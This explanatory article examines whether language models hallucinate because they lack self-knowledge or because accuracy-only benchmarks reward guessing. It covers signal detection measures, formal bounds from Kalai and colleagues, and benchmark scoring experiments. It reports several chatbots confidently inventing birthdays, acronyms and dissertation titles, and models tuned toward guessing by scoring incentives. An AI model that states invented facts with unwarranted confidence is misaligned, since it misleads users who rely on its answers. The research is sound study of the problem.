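# Do language models hallucinate because they lack self-knowledge or because they are rewarded for guessing?

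## What would show that a model lacks self-knowledge, and what would show that it is guessing?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Such models, which run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, answer many factual questions correctly, but they sometimes give a false answer in the same confident tone as a true one. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model. On 11 May 2025 they asked it for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply with a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

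Researchers call this a hallucination: a plausible, confidently stated answer that is false. Some authors count every factual error, but Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reserve the word for errors that come without a suitable warning. Their narrower sense fits the question of why the warning is missing. DeepSeek-V3 could have abstained, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Other chatbots also answer when they could abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

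Two stages of training could be responsible for hallucinations. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text and picks up grammar, style and facts. The result is a base model, which will continue any text but has no settled habit of answering questions or declining them. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example conversations and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of responses that score highly. Many of the tests developers use to compare finished models have accuracy-only scoring, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention.

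A model that doesn't know Kalai's birthday is simply ignorant of a fact, and every model will be ignorant of something. Ignorance alone does not produce a hallucination, because the model can still abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes this point against the view that hallucinations are inevitable. There are three candidate explanations for why a model that doesn't have the answer gives one anyway.

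- **Missing signal.** Nothing in the model's computation differs usably between a date it has learned and a date it is making up. The model lacks self-knowledge, meaning the ability to tell the questions it will answer correctly from those it will get wrong.
- **Low threshold.** The model does register that the date is doubtful, but its answering threshold (how likely to be correct an answer must seem before the model gives it) is so low that a long shot clears it. This is guessing in the ordinary sense.
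- **Disconnected signal.** Information about the doubt exists somewhere in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word, but has little influence on whether it answers.

Psychologists drew much the same distinctions for human memory thirty years ago. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) proposed that a person asked a question retrieves a best candidate answer, estimates the probability that it is correct, and gives it only if that probability meets a threshold. The payoffs for right and wrong answers set the threshold. Performance can suffer because the estimates do not separate right candidates from wrong ones, because the threshold is in the wrong place, or because the decision to answer does not follow the estimate. These problems are all separate from how much the person remembers. For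 example, an eyewitness with a very poor memory but perfect monitoring could give testimony with few details and no errors.

### Separating the signal from the threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of the study of perception, provides measurements for testing both explanations. It describes an observer who responds whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) apply the theory to hallucination in *Machine Psychometrics*. In their account, a model may assert something false because it cannot tell good evidence from poor, or because its threshold for asserting is too low.

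Suppose that a model has a candidate answer to every question, some of them correct and some wrong. Giving a correct candidate is a hit, and giving a wrong one is a false alarm, which is a hallucination if the model states it confidently. If H is the share of correct candidates that the model gives and F the share of wrong candidates that it gives, the simplest form of the theory defines

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

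criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity is the distance between the evidence for correct candidates and the evidence for wrong ones. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a positive value means caution.

A model might have one candidate answer for each of 100 questions, 60 of them correct and 40 wrong. If it gives 84% of the correct candidates and 50% of the wrong ones, its d′ is about 1 and its c about −0.5, and the user sees roughly 50 correct answers and 20 errors. A more cautious model that gives 50% of the same correct candidates and 16% of the wrong ones also has a d′ of about 1, but its c is about +0.5, and the user sees 30 correct answers and about 6 errors. The cautious model makes less than a third as many errors, though it is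 no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

A single score can hide this kind of difference. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a related decision, whether a model should call an external tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma seldom called the tool even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have, so a change that corrected one model would have made the other worse.

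The formula for d′ assumes that both sets of evidence follow bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that this assumption fails badly when the task is to judge one's own answers, and they recommend a measure that doesn't need it, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic). This is the area under the curve formed by plotting H against F as the threshold moves from very strict to very lenient. It equals the probability that a confidence signal ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

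Suppose two correct answers have confidence scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. This calculation doesn't use the threshold for answering, so a model that answers everything and a model that answers only above 0.8 have the same AUROC if they have the same scores. Halving every score also leaves the AUROC unchanged.

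Fleming and Lau point out that AUROC tends to rise when the task gets easier, even if the person's insight into their own performance has not improved. Comparisons between two models, or between one model before and after training, are therefore safest when accuracy is similar. Each AUROC score also describes only one signal. A model's stated confidence might score 0.6 while a measurement taken from its activations scores 0.8, a gap that the disconnected-signal explanation predicts.

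Calibration is a different property, the agreement between stated or implied confidence and the actual share of correct answers. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Yona and colleagues note, yet its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the reverse case of someone who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person is very badly calibrated but has perfect discrimination, because a threshold of 99.5% would remove all the errors without removing any correct answers. No threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones for the model that always reports 60%.

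*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two small models on 5,000 trivia questions, using the probability each model gave to its own answer as the evidence. Llama-3 was better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.089, against 0.112 for Mistral. A version of d′ that allows for unequal curves was higher for Mistral, at 1.97 against 1.39, and Cacioli concluded that Mistral was the better discriminator and needed only a different threshold. But the AUROC for the same answers was higher for Llama-3, at 0.77 against 0.71, and grouping the scores differently lowered Mistral's d′ to about 1.5. These results show that calibration and discrimination are separate measurements, but they are weak evidence about which model has better self-knowledge.

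### Two models with the same error rate

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 60 right and 40 wrong while expressing equal confidence in every answer. Each has a coverage (the share of questions it answers) of 100% and a risk (the share of its answers that are wrong) of 40%. Now suppose each model must abstain on 40 questions of its choice.

The model with perfect self-knowledge withholds its 40 errors and keeps its 60 correct answers. The model with no self-knowledge can only withhold 40 answers at random, which leaves about 36 correct and 24 wrong. It hallucinates less often than before, but users have no more reason to trust the answers it still gives.

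Models in use fall between these extremes. Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC values for realistic factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. The middle row of the table is based on an AUROC of 0.79, assuming bell curves of equal width.

| Self-knowledge | Before: correct / wrong | After 40 abstentions: correct / wrong | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (AUROC 1) | 60 / 40 | 60 / 0 | 0% |
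| Partial (AUROC 0.79) | 60 / 40 | about 46 / 14 | about 23% |
| None (AUROC 0.5) | 60 / 40 | about 36 / 24 | 40% |

The three rows are identical before any abstentions, so even a high error rate, with absurd errors, can't show whether a model lacks self-knowledge or has it and guesses anyway. Koriat and Goldsmith got the bottom row's result by simulating a person whose candidate answers were correct half the time. When the person's estimates of how likely each answer was to be correct were unrelated to whether it was correct, withholding answers reduced the number of correct answers given without improving accuracy.

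A model with only partial self-knowledge loses correct answers when it withholds uncertain ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it was below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. The simulated data were shaped to match one published calibration chart, so the exact percentages would differ for another model. This loss makes the two explanations harder to separate, because a developer whose model only partly distinguishes its correct answers from its errors may deliberately set a low confidence threshold for answering rather than lose half of the correct answers.

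### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

Since ordinary errors look alike, an experimenter has to read the signal directly, move the threshold, or do both.

Researchers can look for a signal by asking the model for its confidence or by measuring P(True), the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. They can also ask the same question repeatedly and check whether the answers agree, or train a probe, a small classifier that reads information from the model's internal activations. If all of these measures stayed near an AUROC of 0.5 on some set of questions, the missing-signal explanation would be the natural one for those questions, although a better probe might still find a signal. A high AUROC refutes the missing-signal explanation but does not show whether the model uses the information. For example, someone who asks DeepSeek-V3 the same question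 three times and gets three different dates has reason to doubt them, but the disagreement does not establish that the model had any usable sign of doubt during a single reply.

An experimenter can move the threshold with a stated scoring rule, a prompt that tells the model how errors and abstentions are scored. Kalai and colleagues call this an open rubric. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If the model had only been guessing, its errors should now fall much faster than its correct answers. A model whose signal is missing or disconnected will either carry on as before or abstain indiscriminately, and only a probe or a similar measurement can then distinguish the two problems. An experimenter can also move the threshold by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations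 to change its behaviour. Dong and colleagues used steering to shift several models' criterion for deciding whether to call a tool.

All of this assumes that a model's threshold can move independently of its sensitivity. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models classified texts as AI-written or not after a prompt stated how common AI texts were. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% shifted the threshold towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons and left sensitivity approximately unchanged. In the other 24, the models gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. The threshold therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so a model may look reckless under one instruction and careful under another.

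Behaviour alone can mislead, even in a test designed to measure self-monitoring. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) had 20 models answer questions and then choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Eight withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than correct ones, and the gap was widest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 39 percentage points. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers although nearly all were correct. Five models, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept almost everything. Cacioli reads this as consistent with the five models having a signal of whether an answer is correct that does not govern their decision to keep it, but it is equally consistent with their having no such signal or a very low confidence threshold for keeping an answer.

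In a further task, the models could answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as a failure to use, before answering, the self-monitoring it had shown afterwards. But a hint earned at most half credit and declining a quarter, so answering directly scored best whenever the model was more than 50% likely to be right. Sonnet averaged 0.91 out of 1, so it may have had a sensible threshold for answering directly and seen few questions where its chance of being right fell below it.

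## Why does a model trained only to predict text invent facts?

During pretraining a model receives text to imitate, with no labels marking which statements are true. Training lowers its cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from the training distribution, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives x. Cross-entropy is low when the model gives high probability to what people actually write. Base models seldom misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the data. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compare learning birthdays, which follow no such pattern, to labelling photographs of pets with the pet's birthday, a task at which any algorithm would make errors.

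Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that predicts text well will invent certain kinds of facts. Their example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard predicts well when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that writes whole sentences like this one by choosing likely words will nearly always write false ones, because the plausible lunches that nobody ate vastly outnumber the real ones. Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues later extended the argument to models that receive questions and can say "I don't know", by relating writing text to the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid.

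### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues divide plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, with |V| and |E| texts respectively. Training texts follow a distribution p that contains no errors, and the base model learns its own distribution p̂. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text drawn from p̂ belongs to E.

The judging task is called "Is it valid?", or IIV. Half of the test texts come from p, so they are valid, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can act as the judge. It labels a text valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, which is the probability each error would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. The share of test texts that it labels wrongly is err_iiv. For every base model,

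err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

Suppose the training distribution consists of statements of 1,000 people's birthdays, each equally common. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays and nothing about the other 200, so it spreads its probability for each of those 200 people evenly over 365 dates. Each learned birthday has a probability of 1/1,000, far above the threshold of 1/364,000, while each date for the other 200 people has a probability of 1/365,000, just below it.

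As a judge, this model accepts the 800 true statements it has learned and rejects everything else, including the other 200 true ones. Those 200 make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The 800 learned statements account for 80% of both the training distribution and the model's output, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 20% minus about 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's real error rate is 19.9%, because its guesses about the 200 people are right one time in 365.

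The proof works the same way. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its probability of 1/(2|E|) in the test. If the judge rejects valid texts that make up some share of the training distribution, 20% in the example, then when δ is small the model must give roughly the same share of its own probability to texts below the threshold. Valid texts can take up very little of that share, at most |V|/|E| in total, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

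### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A model with a large δ could avoid the bound. One that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites documents from an error-free training set. But both predict text poorly, because the first gives almost no probability to most of what people write and the second gives none to true statements missing from its training documents.

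Pretraining works against such models. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 80% of the training distribution but only 70% of the model's output. Multiplying the model's probabilities for those texts by a factor slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the cross-entropy. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the magnitude of the cross-entropy's slope with respect to this factor at 1. A network flexible enough to make this simple adjustment should have made it during training, leaving δ near zero.

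A small δ is a weak form of calibration and requires very little knowledge. Even a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

### What one-off facts reveal about missing ones

The 200 unlearned birthdays in the example were assumed. A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates how many facts are missing from real training data. The chance that the next observation will be something new is roughly the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once. If all the birthday mentions in a corpus are put in random order, the last one is new only if that person's birthday is mentioned nowhere else in the corpus. The chance of this is the share of one-off mentions, and the next mention is about as likely to be new as the last one was.

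Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts whose correct answers are random and independent of one another. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

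For birthdays |E_c| is 364, so the first correction is about half a percentage point. The second, which allows for chance in the sampling, matters more than the rounded statement suggests. With a million training examples it is about 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed error rate from 20% to about 8%. With a billion it is half a point. The 20% is also a share of mentions, not people. If a corpus mentions Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each, in their obituaries, the singleton rate is 20%, although two of the three people appear only once. The error rate also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them.

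The proof concerns people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data, not those whose birthdays appeared once. Since the data contain no information about a missing birthday, the proof can treat the true date as drawn at random after training. However the judge classifies the 365 dates, its expected error for that person is then one half. The main bound doubles this, which gives one error for every missing fact. The one-off facts are used only to estimate how many facts are missing, so the same bound would apply to a model that remembered all of them perfectly.

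### Doubt in the distribution, confidence in the answer

The supplement by Kalai and colleagues describes a model that comes very close to this minimum. It memorises every answer in the training data. If a question's answer never appeared there, the model abstains exactly as often as the training distribution does for that question and divides the remaining probability equally among all possible answers. Its δ is zero, and for large N its error rate is at most approximately the singleton rate.

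If Adam Kalai's birthday were missing from the data, this model would give each of the 365 dates the same small probability. For a birthday it had memorised, it would give one date all the probability not assigned to abstaining. Anyone comparing the two distributions could tell which birthday the model had memorised, so its self-knowledge is nearly perfect. But a model produces text by sampling from its distribution, and a single sample contains only one date, worded the same way whether it was memorised or guessed.

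A model trained only to predict text hallucinates birthdays because it imitates people who usually know the dates they write down. It does this even though no scoring rule has rewarded it for guessing and it has a signal of its own ignorance. It says "I don't know" as often as those people do, regardless of what it knows itself. More examples of "I don't know" in the training text would not solve the problem, because they would have to occur on the questions the model can't answer, and the people writing the text can't know which those are.

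This is closest to the disconnected signal among the three candidate explanations. A base model has no answering threshold that a developer could have set too low, and the uncertainty in its distribution does not affect whether it gives a date. But the theorem shows only that such a model is possible, so experiments are needed to determine whether real base models resemble it.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 answers amounted to "Paris", the confidence was 70%. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, using mathematics problems, trivia and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be difficult for earlier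 OpenAI models. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, but many post-trained models were not.

Their explanation resembles the argument about δ. If a model gave 70% of its probability to its most probable answers but they were right only 60% of the time, shifting some of that probability elsewhere would reduce the cross-entropy. To make that shift, the model must have some representation, before it starts writing, of how likely it is to give a particular answer. This is good evidence that real base models' distributions reflect uncertainty about facts, although a user who receives one answer doesn't see it. A model can also be well calibrated on average and still give nearly all its probability to some wrong answers.

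### Tests of the link with one-off facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the share of one-off facts in the training data. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, then generated 10,000 of its own. As the share of one-off records rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate can be lower than the one-off share without violating the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

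Miao and Kearns found the same relationship when they fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. They also tested the other half of the theory by deliberately making models worse calibrated. For the smallest T5 model, with a one-off share of 28%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times late in training. Hallucinations in freely generated biographies fell by about 40%. The model still made about as many errors when asked for a particular fact, so it had not become more knowledgeable. They suggest that it now wrote more often about facts it had learned well.

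In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, repeating examples early in training reduced hallucinations by only 8–10%, and repeating them late increased hallucinations. Miao and Kearns found that the size of the effects varied too much between models for the bound to be treated as an equation. Their experiments support the direction of the effect it predicts in small models trained on artificial data, but do not show how much of the hallucination in a large model trained on the web comes from missing facts.

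### Invented references and limited memory

The theorem assumes error-free training text and one fixed way of writing each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations where these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that facts are random, and a model may hallucinate less when they follow a pattern. Kalai and Vempala give the example of people who eat predictable lunches, whose habits a model can learn. Their argument also gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

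Invented references are harder to explain. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. Books and papers usually appear many times in training data, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low and the one-off bound predicts few errors. The general bound still applies, because a model can also fail to distinguish valid from invalid statements when its design suits the task poorly or when it hasn't stored the relevant training data. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity as a possible cause, since a network must store much more than titles.

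Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that has limited memory but no missing facts. The model has read a complete list of facts, such as all valid identification numbers, and must give its confidence that a given claim is on the list. Any claim not on the list counts as false. They prove that when facts are rare among plausible claims, the best use of limited memory is to give every fact high confidence and each false claim either zero confidence or exactly the same confidence as the facts. A list of short fingerprints works similarly: it takes less space than the full entries but cannot distinguish a true entry from a false one with the same fingerprint. Small networks trained on random strings showed this pattern of errors, as did larger models fine-tuned on synthetic identifiers and real book numbers.

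A calibrated model that has never read a person's birthday spreads its probability over many dates, so its uncertainty is detectable. In Guo and Li's setting, however, the model cannot distinguish some false claims from true ones, so that signal is missing. Their theorem concerns judging claims one at a time and does not show how many of a chatbot's invented references arise this way, but it makes missing self-knowledge a plausible explanation for errors on facts that were in the training data.

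### Why the authors deny that hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Vempala, who presented the work on the group's behalf in December 2025, said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Some accounts nevertheless treated the paper as proof that language models will always hallucinate, including The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* and an Illinois Tech library guide, *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*.

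The bound allows a model to avoid these errors by abstaining. If the model in the birthday example said "I don't know" instead of naming a date for the 200 people, it would make no errors. If the training text never contained that phrase, δ would rise from zero to 20%, because the phrase would make up a fifth of the model's output and none of the training distribution. The bound would then fall below zero and rule nothing out. When Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models should be poorly calibrated, they mean calibration to the distribution of text. If a model abstained on those 200 people and expressed full confidence in the other 800 birthdays, its stated confidence would still match its accuracy perfectly.

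Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's original framework to prove that a model which gives any probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not remove the problem. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that very few of them are, so it does not cover new statements that a model can work out by reasoning. For arbitrary facts, it means that a model can reliably avoid hallucinating only if it keeps to what it has read or abstains.

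To reliably avoid inventing facts, a model must distinguish what it has read from what it has not. A database can do this exactly by checking its list, but a network has limited memory. Guo and Li show that eliminating false claims takes a great deal of memory unless the network also rejects more true ones. A developer can still prevent hallucination in their setting, but may have to give up correct answers to do so, and each lost answer lowers the model's score on a test that measures only accuracy.

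## Why does accuracy-only scoring reward guessing?

Under accuracy-only scoring, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average and an abstention earns none, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that if a grader gives every response either 1 or 0, and every abstention 0, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. The proof assumes only that at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

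An error penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only when

p > t = L/(1 + L)

C. K. Chow published this reject rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems, which can decline to classify an unclear input. Suppose a model has an answer that is 60% likely to be correct. With no penalty for wrong answers, answering earns 0.6 points on average. With a penalty of 1, it still earns 0.2. With a penalty of 3, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain, because an answer must now be at least 75% likely to be correct to be worth giving.

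According to *Paper close reading*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the American SAT deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer until 2016. On questions with five options, a blind guess earned nothing on average, but a student who could rule out one option could expect to gain by guessing among the other four.

Accuracy-only scoring also gives no credit for self-knowledge. The table shows scores for the earlier models, which would get 60 of 100 questions right if they answered everything, before and after they abstain on 40.

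| | Correct / wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 / 40 | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| Abstains with perfect self-knowledge | 60 / 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Abstains with partial self-knowledge (AUROC 0.79) | 46 / 14 | 46 | 32 | 4 |
| Abstains with no self-knowledge | 36 / 24 | 36 | 12 | −36 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model with perfect self-knowledge gains nothing by abstaining, and a model with partial self-knowledge loses 14 points. With a penalty of 1, abstaining raises the score of the model with partial self-knowledge but not of the model with none, because each answer the latter withholds is 60% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, the model with no self-knowledge would do best to abstain on every question and score zero.

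The incentive to answer is therefore the same whether or not a model can tell which of its answers are wrong. The derivation explains why a developer who wants a high accuracy score would want a model that guesses, but it doesn't show whether any particular model can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks featured on four popular leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The nine included two multiple-choice exams (GPQA and MMLU-Pro), the MATH competition problems, SWE-bench (which tests whether a model's software patches work), and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions).

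The exception was WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. The grader is told to give a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the leaderboards' parent collections contain some tests that give credit for expressing uncertainty. One test of social bias includes a question about who probably planted a bomb after a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. But the survey covers the scores that developers most often advertise. A larger gap in the argument is that most of the ten benchmarks test reasoning, coding or following instructions. They could explain invented birthdays only if a habit of guessing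 on such tasks carried over to questions about facts.

SimpleQA is a set of difficult factual questions that tests recall directly. Kalai and colleagues used it to compare two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. They first asked the questions without mentioning scoring, then told the models that only correct answers earn credit, so they should make their best guess.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
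|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first condition, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini despite making nearly four times as many errors. In the second, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher, so its lower accuracy in the first came from caution and not from knowing less.

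The figures also provide evidence about self-knowledge. When GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining, it answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by less than 6 percentage points. If its other answers stayed much the same, only about 9% of the additional answers were correct, compared with 43% of those it had already chosen to give. GPT-5-mini had therefore been abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong. The comparison can't show whether o4-mini had a similar signal about its likely errors and didn't use it, because o4-mini answered nearly every question in both conditions.

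### A check that removes errors and lowers accuracy

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether accuracy-only scoring would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces hallucinations. They used a simple consistency check, in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. The user receives the first answer if the two agree and "I don't know" otherwise.

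In February 2026 they ran four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without the check. They tested each setup once with the plain questions and once with a scoring rule stated in the prompt. Each cell below gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

| | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
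|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model, so a developer who looked only at that column would reject it. The difference between the first two columns is the error rate, which for GPT-5 fell from 44% to 14%. Per 100 questions, the check removed about 30 of GPT-5's errors and 7 of its correct answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 errors and 10 correct answers.

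With a stated rule, the check raised every model's score with and without a penalty, including at penalties of 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with stated rules would consistently encourage developers to adopt the check.

Two details narrow that conclusion. In the second column, the error penalty favours the check even though the prompt doesn't mention the penalty, so the check's advantage there doesn't depend on stating the rule. In the third column, where the stated rule didn't penalise errors, the researchers replaced the abstention step with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. Accuracy rose there because the model chose between two guesses, not because it admitted uncertainty.

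When the prompt states the scoring rule, one system can do well at every penalty, since it can guess when the rule favors guessing and abstain when errors are heavily penalized. Without a stated rule, a developer has to choose a single level of caution, and any choice will lose on some scoreboard. The experiment shows which behavior each scoreboard would reward, but it doesn't show how developers respond to scoreboards.

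### Scoreboards that now penalise errors

Some benchmarks have since adopted error penalties. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models, introduced one in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels out a correct one and, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, refusing to answer carries no penalty, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero.

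*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces the prompt, which tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The prompt doesn't state how much better, so it gives the model no confidence threshold for deciding when to answer.

The size of the penalty can determine which model ranks first. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro led the index with 13 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 10. Gemini answered 54% of the questions correctly and Claude 43%. Artificial Analysis defines its hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions a model fails to get right, including those it declines. That rate was 88% for Gemini and 58% for Claude, which means about 40% of Gemini's responses were wrong, compared with 33% of Claude's. If the index deducted 3 points per error instead of 1, Claude would have scored higher, with about −56 points to Gemini's −67.

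Artificial Analysis also includes AA-Omniscience in its general ranking of models, which addresses Kalai and colleagues' complaint that few developers pay attention to specialised hallucination tests. In the November 2026 version, accuracy on the benchmark counts for 10% of the total score and avoiding hallucination for 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

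Together these weights discourage guessing more than the index does. For a model that gets half the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and abstains on the rest, one more wrong answer lowers its total twice as much as one more correct answer raises it. The model should therefore answer only when it is at least two-thirds likely to be right. But tests that make up another 45% of the ranking, including questions from Humanity's Last Exam, still count only whether the first attempt succeeds.

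*Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, follows the proposal of Kalai and colleagues more closely. In one part of the test, the prompt includes a scoring rule, 3 points for a correct answer and minus 1 for a wrong one, and an instruction to answer only above 25% confidence. In another part, the stated scores are 1 and minus 4, and the threshold is 80%. Both thresholds follow from Chow's rule.

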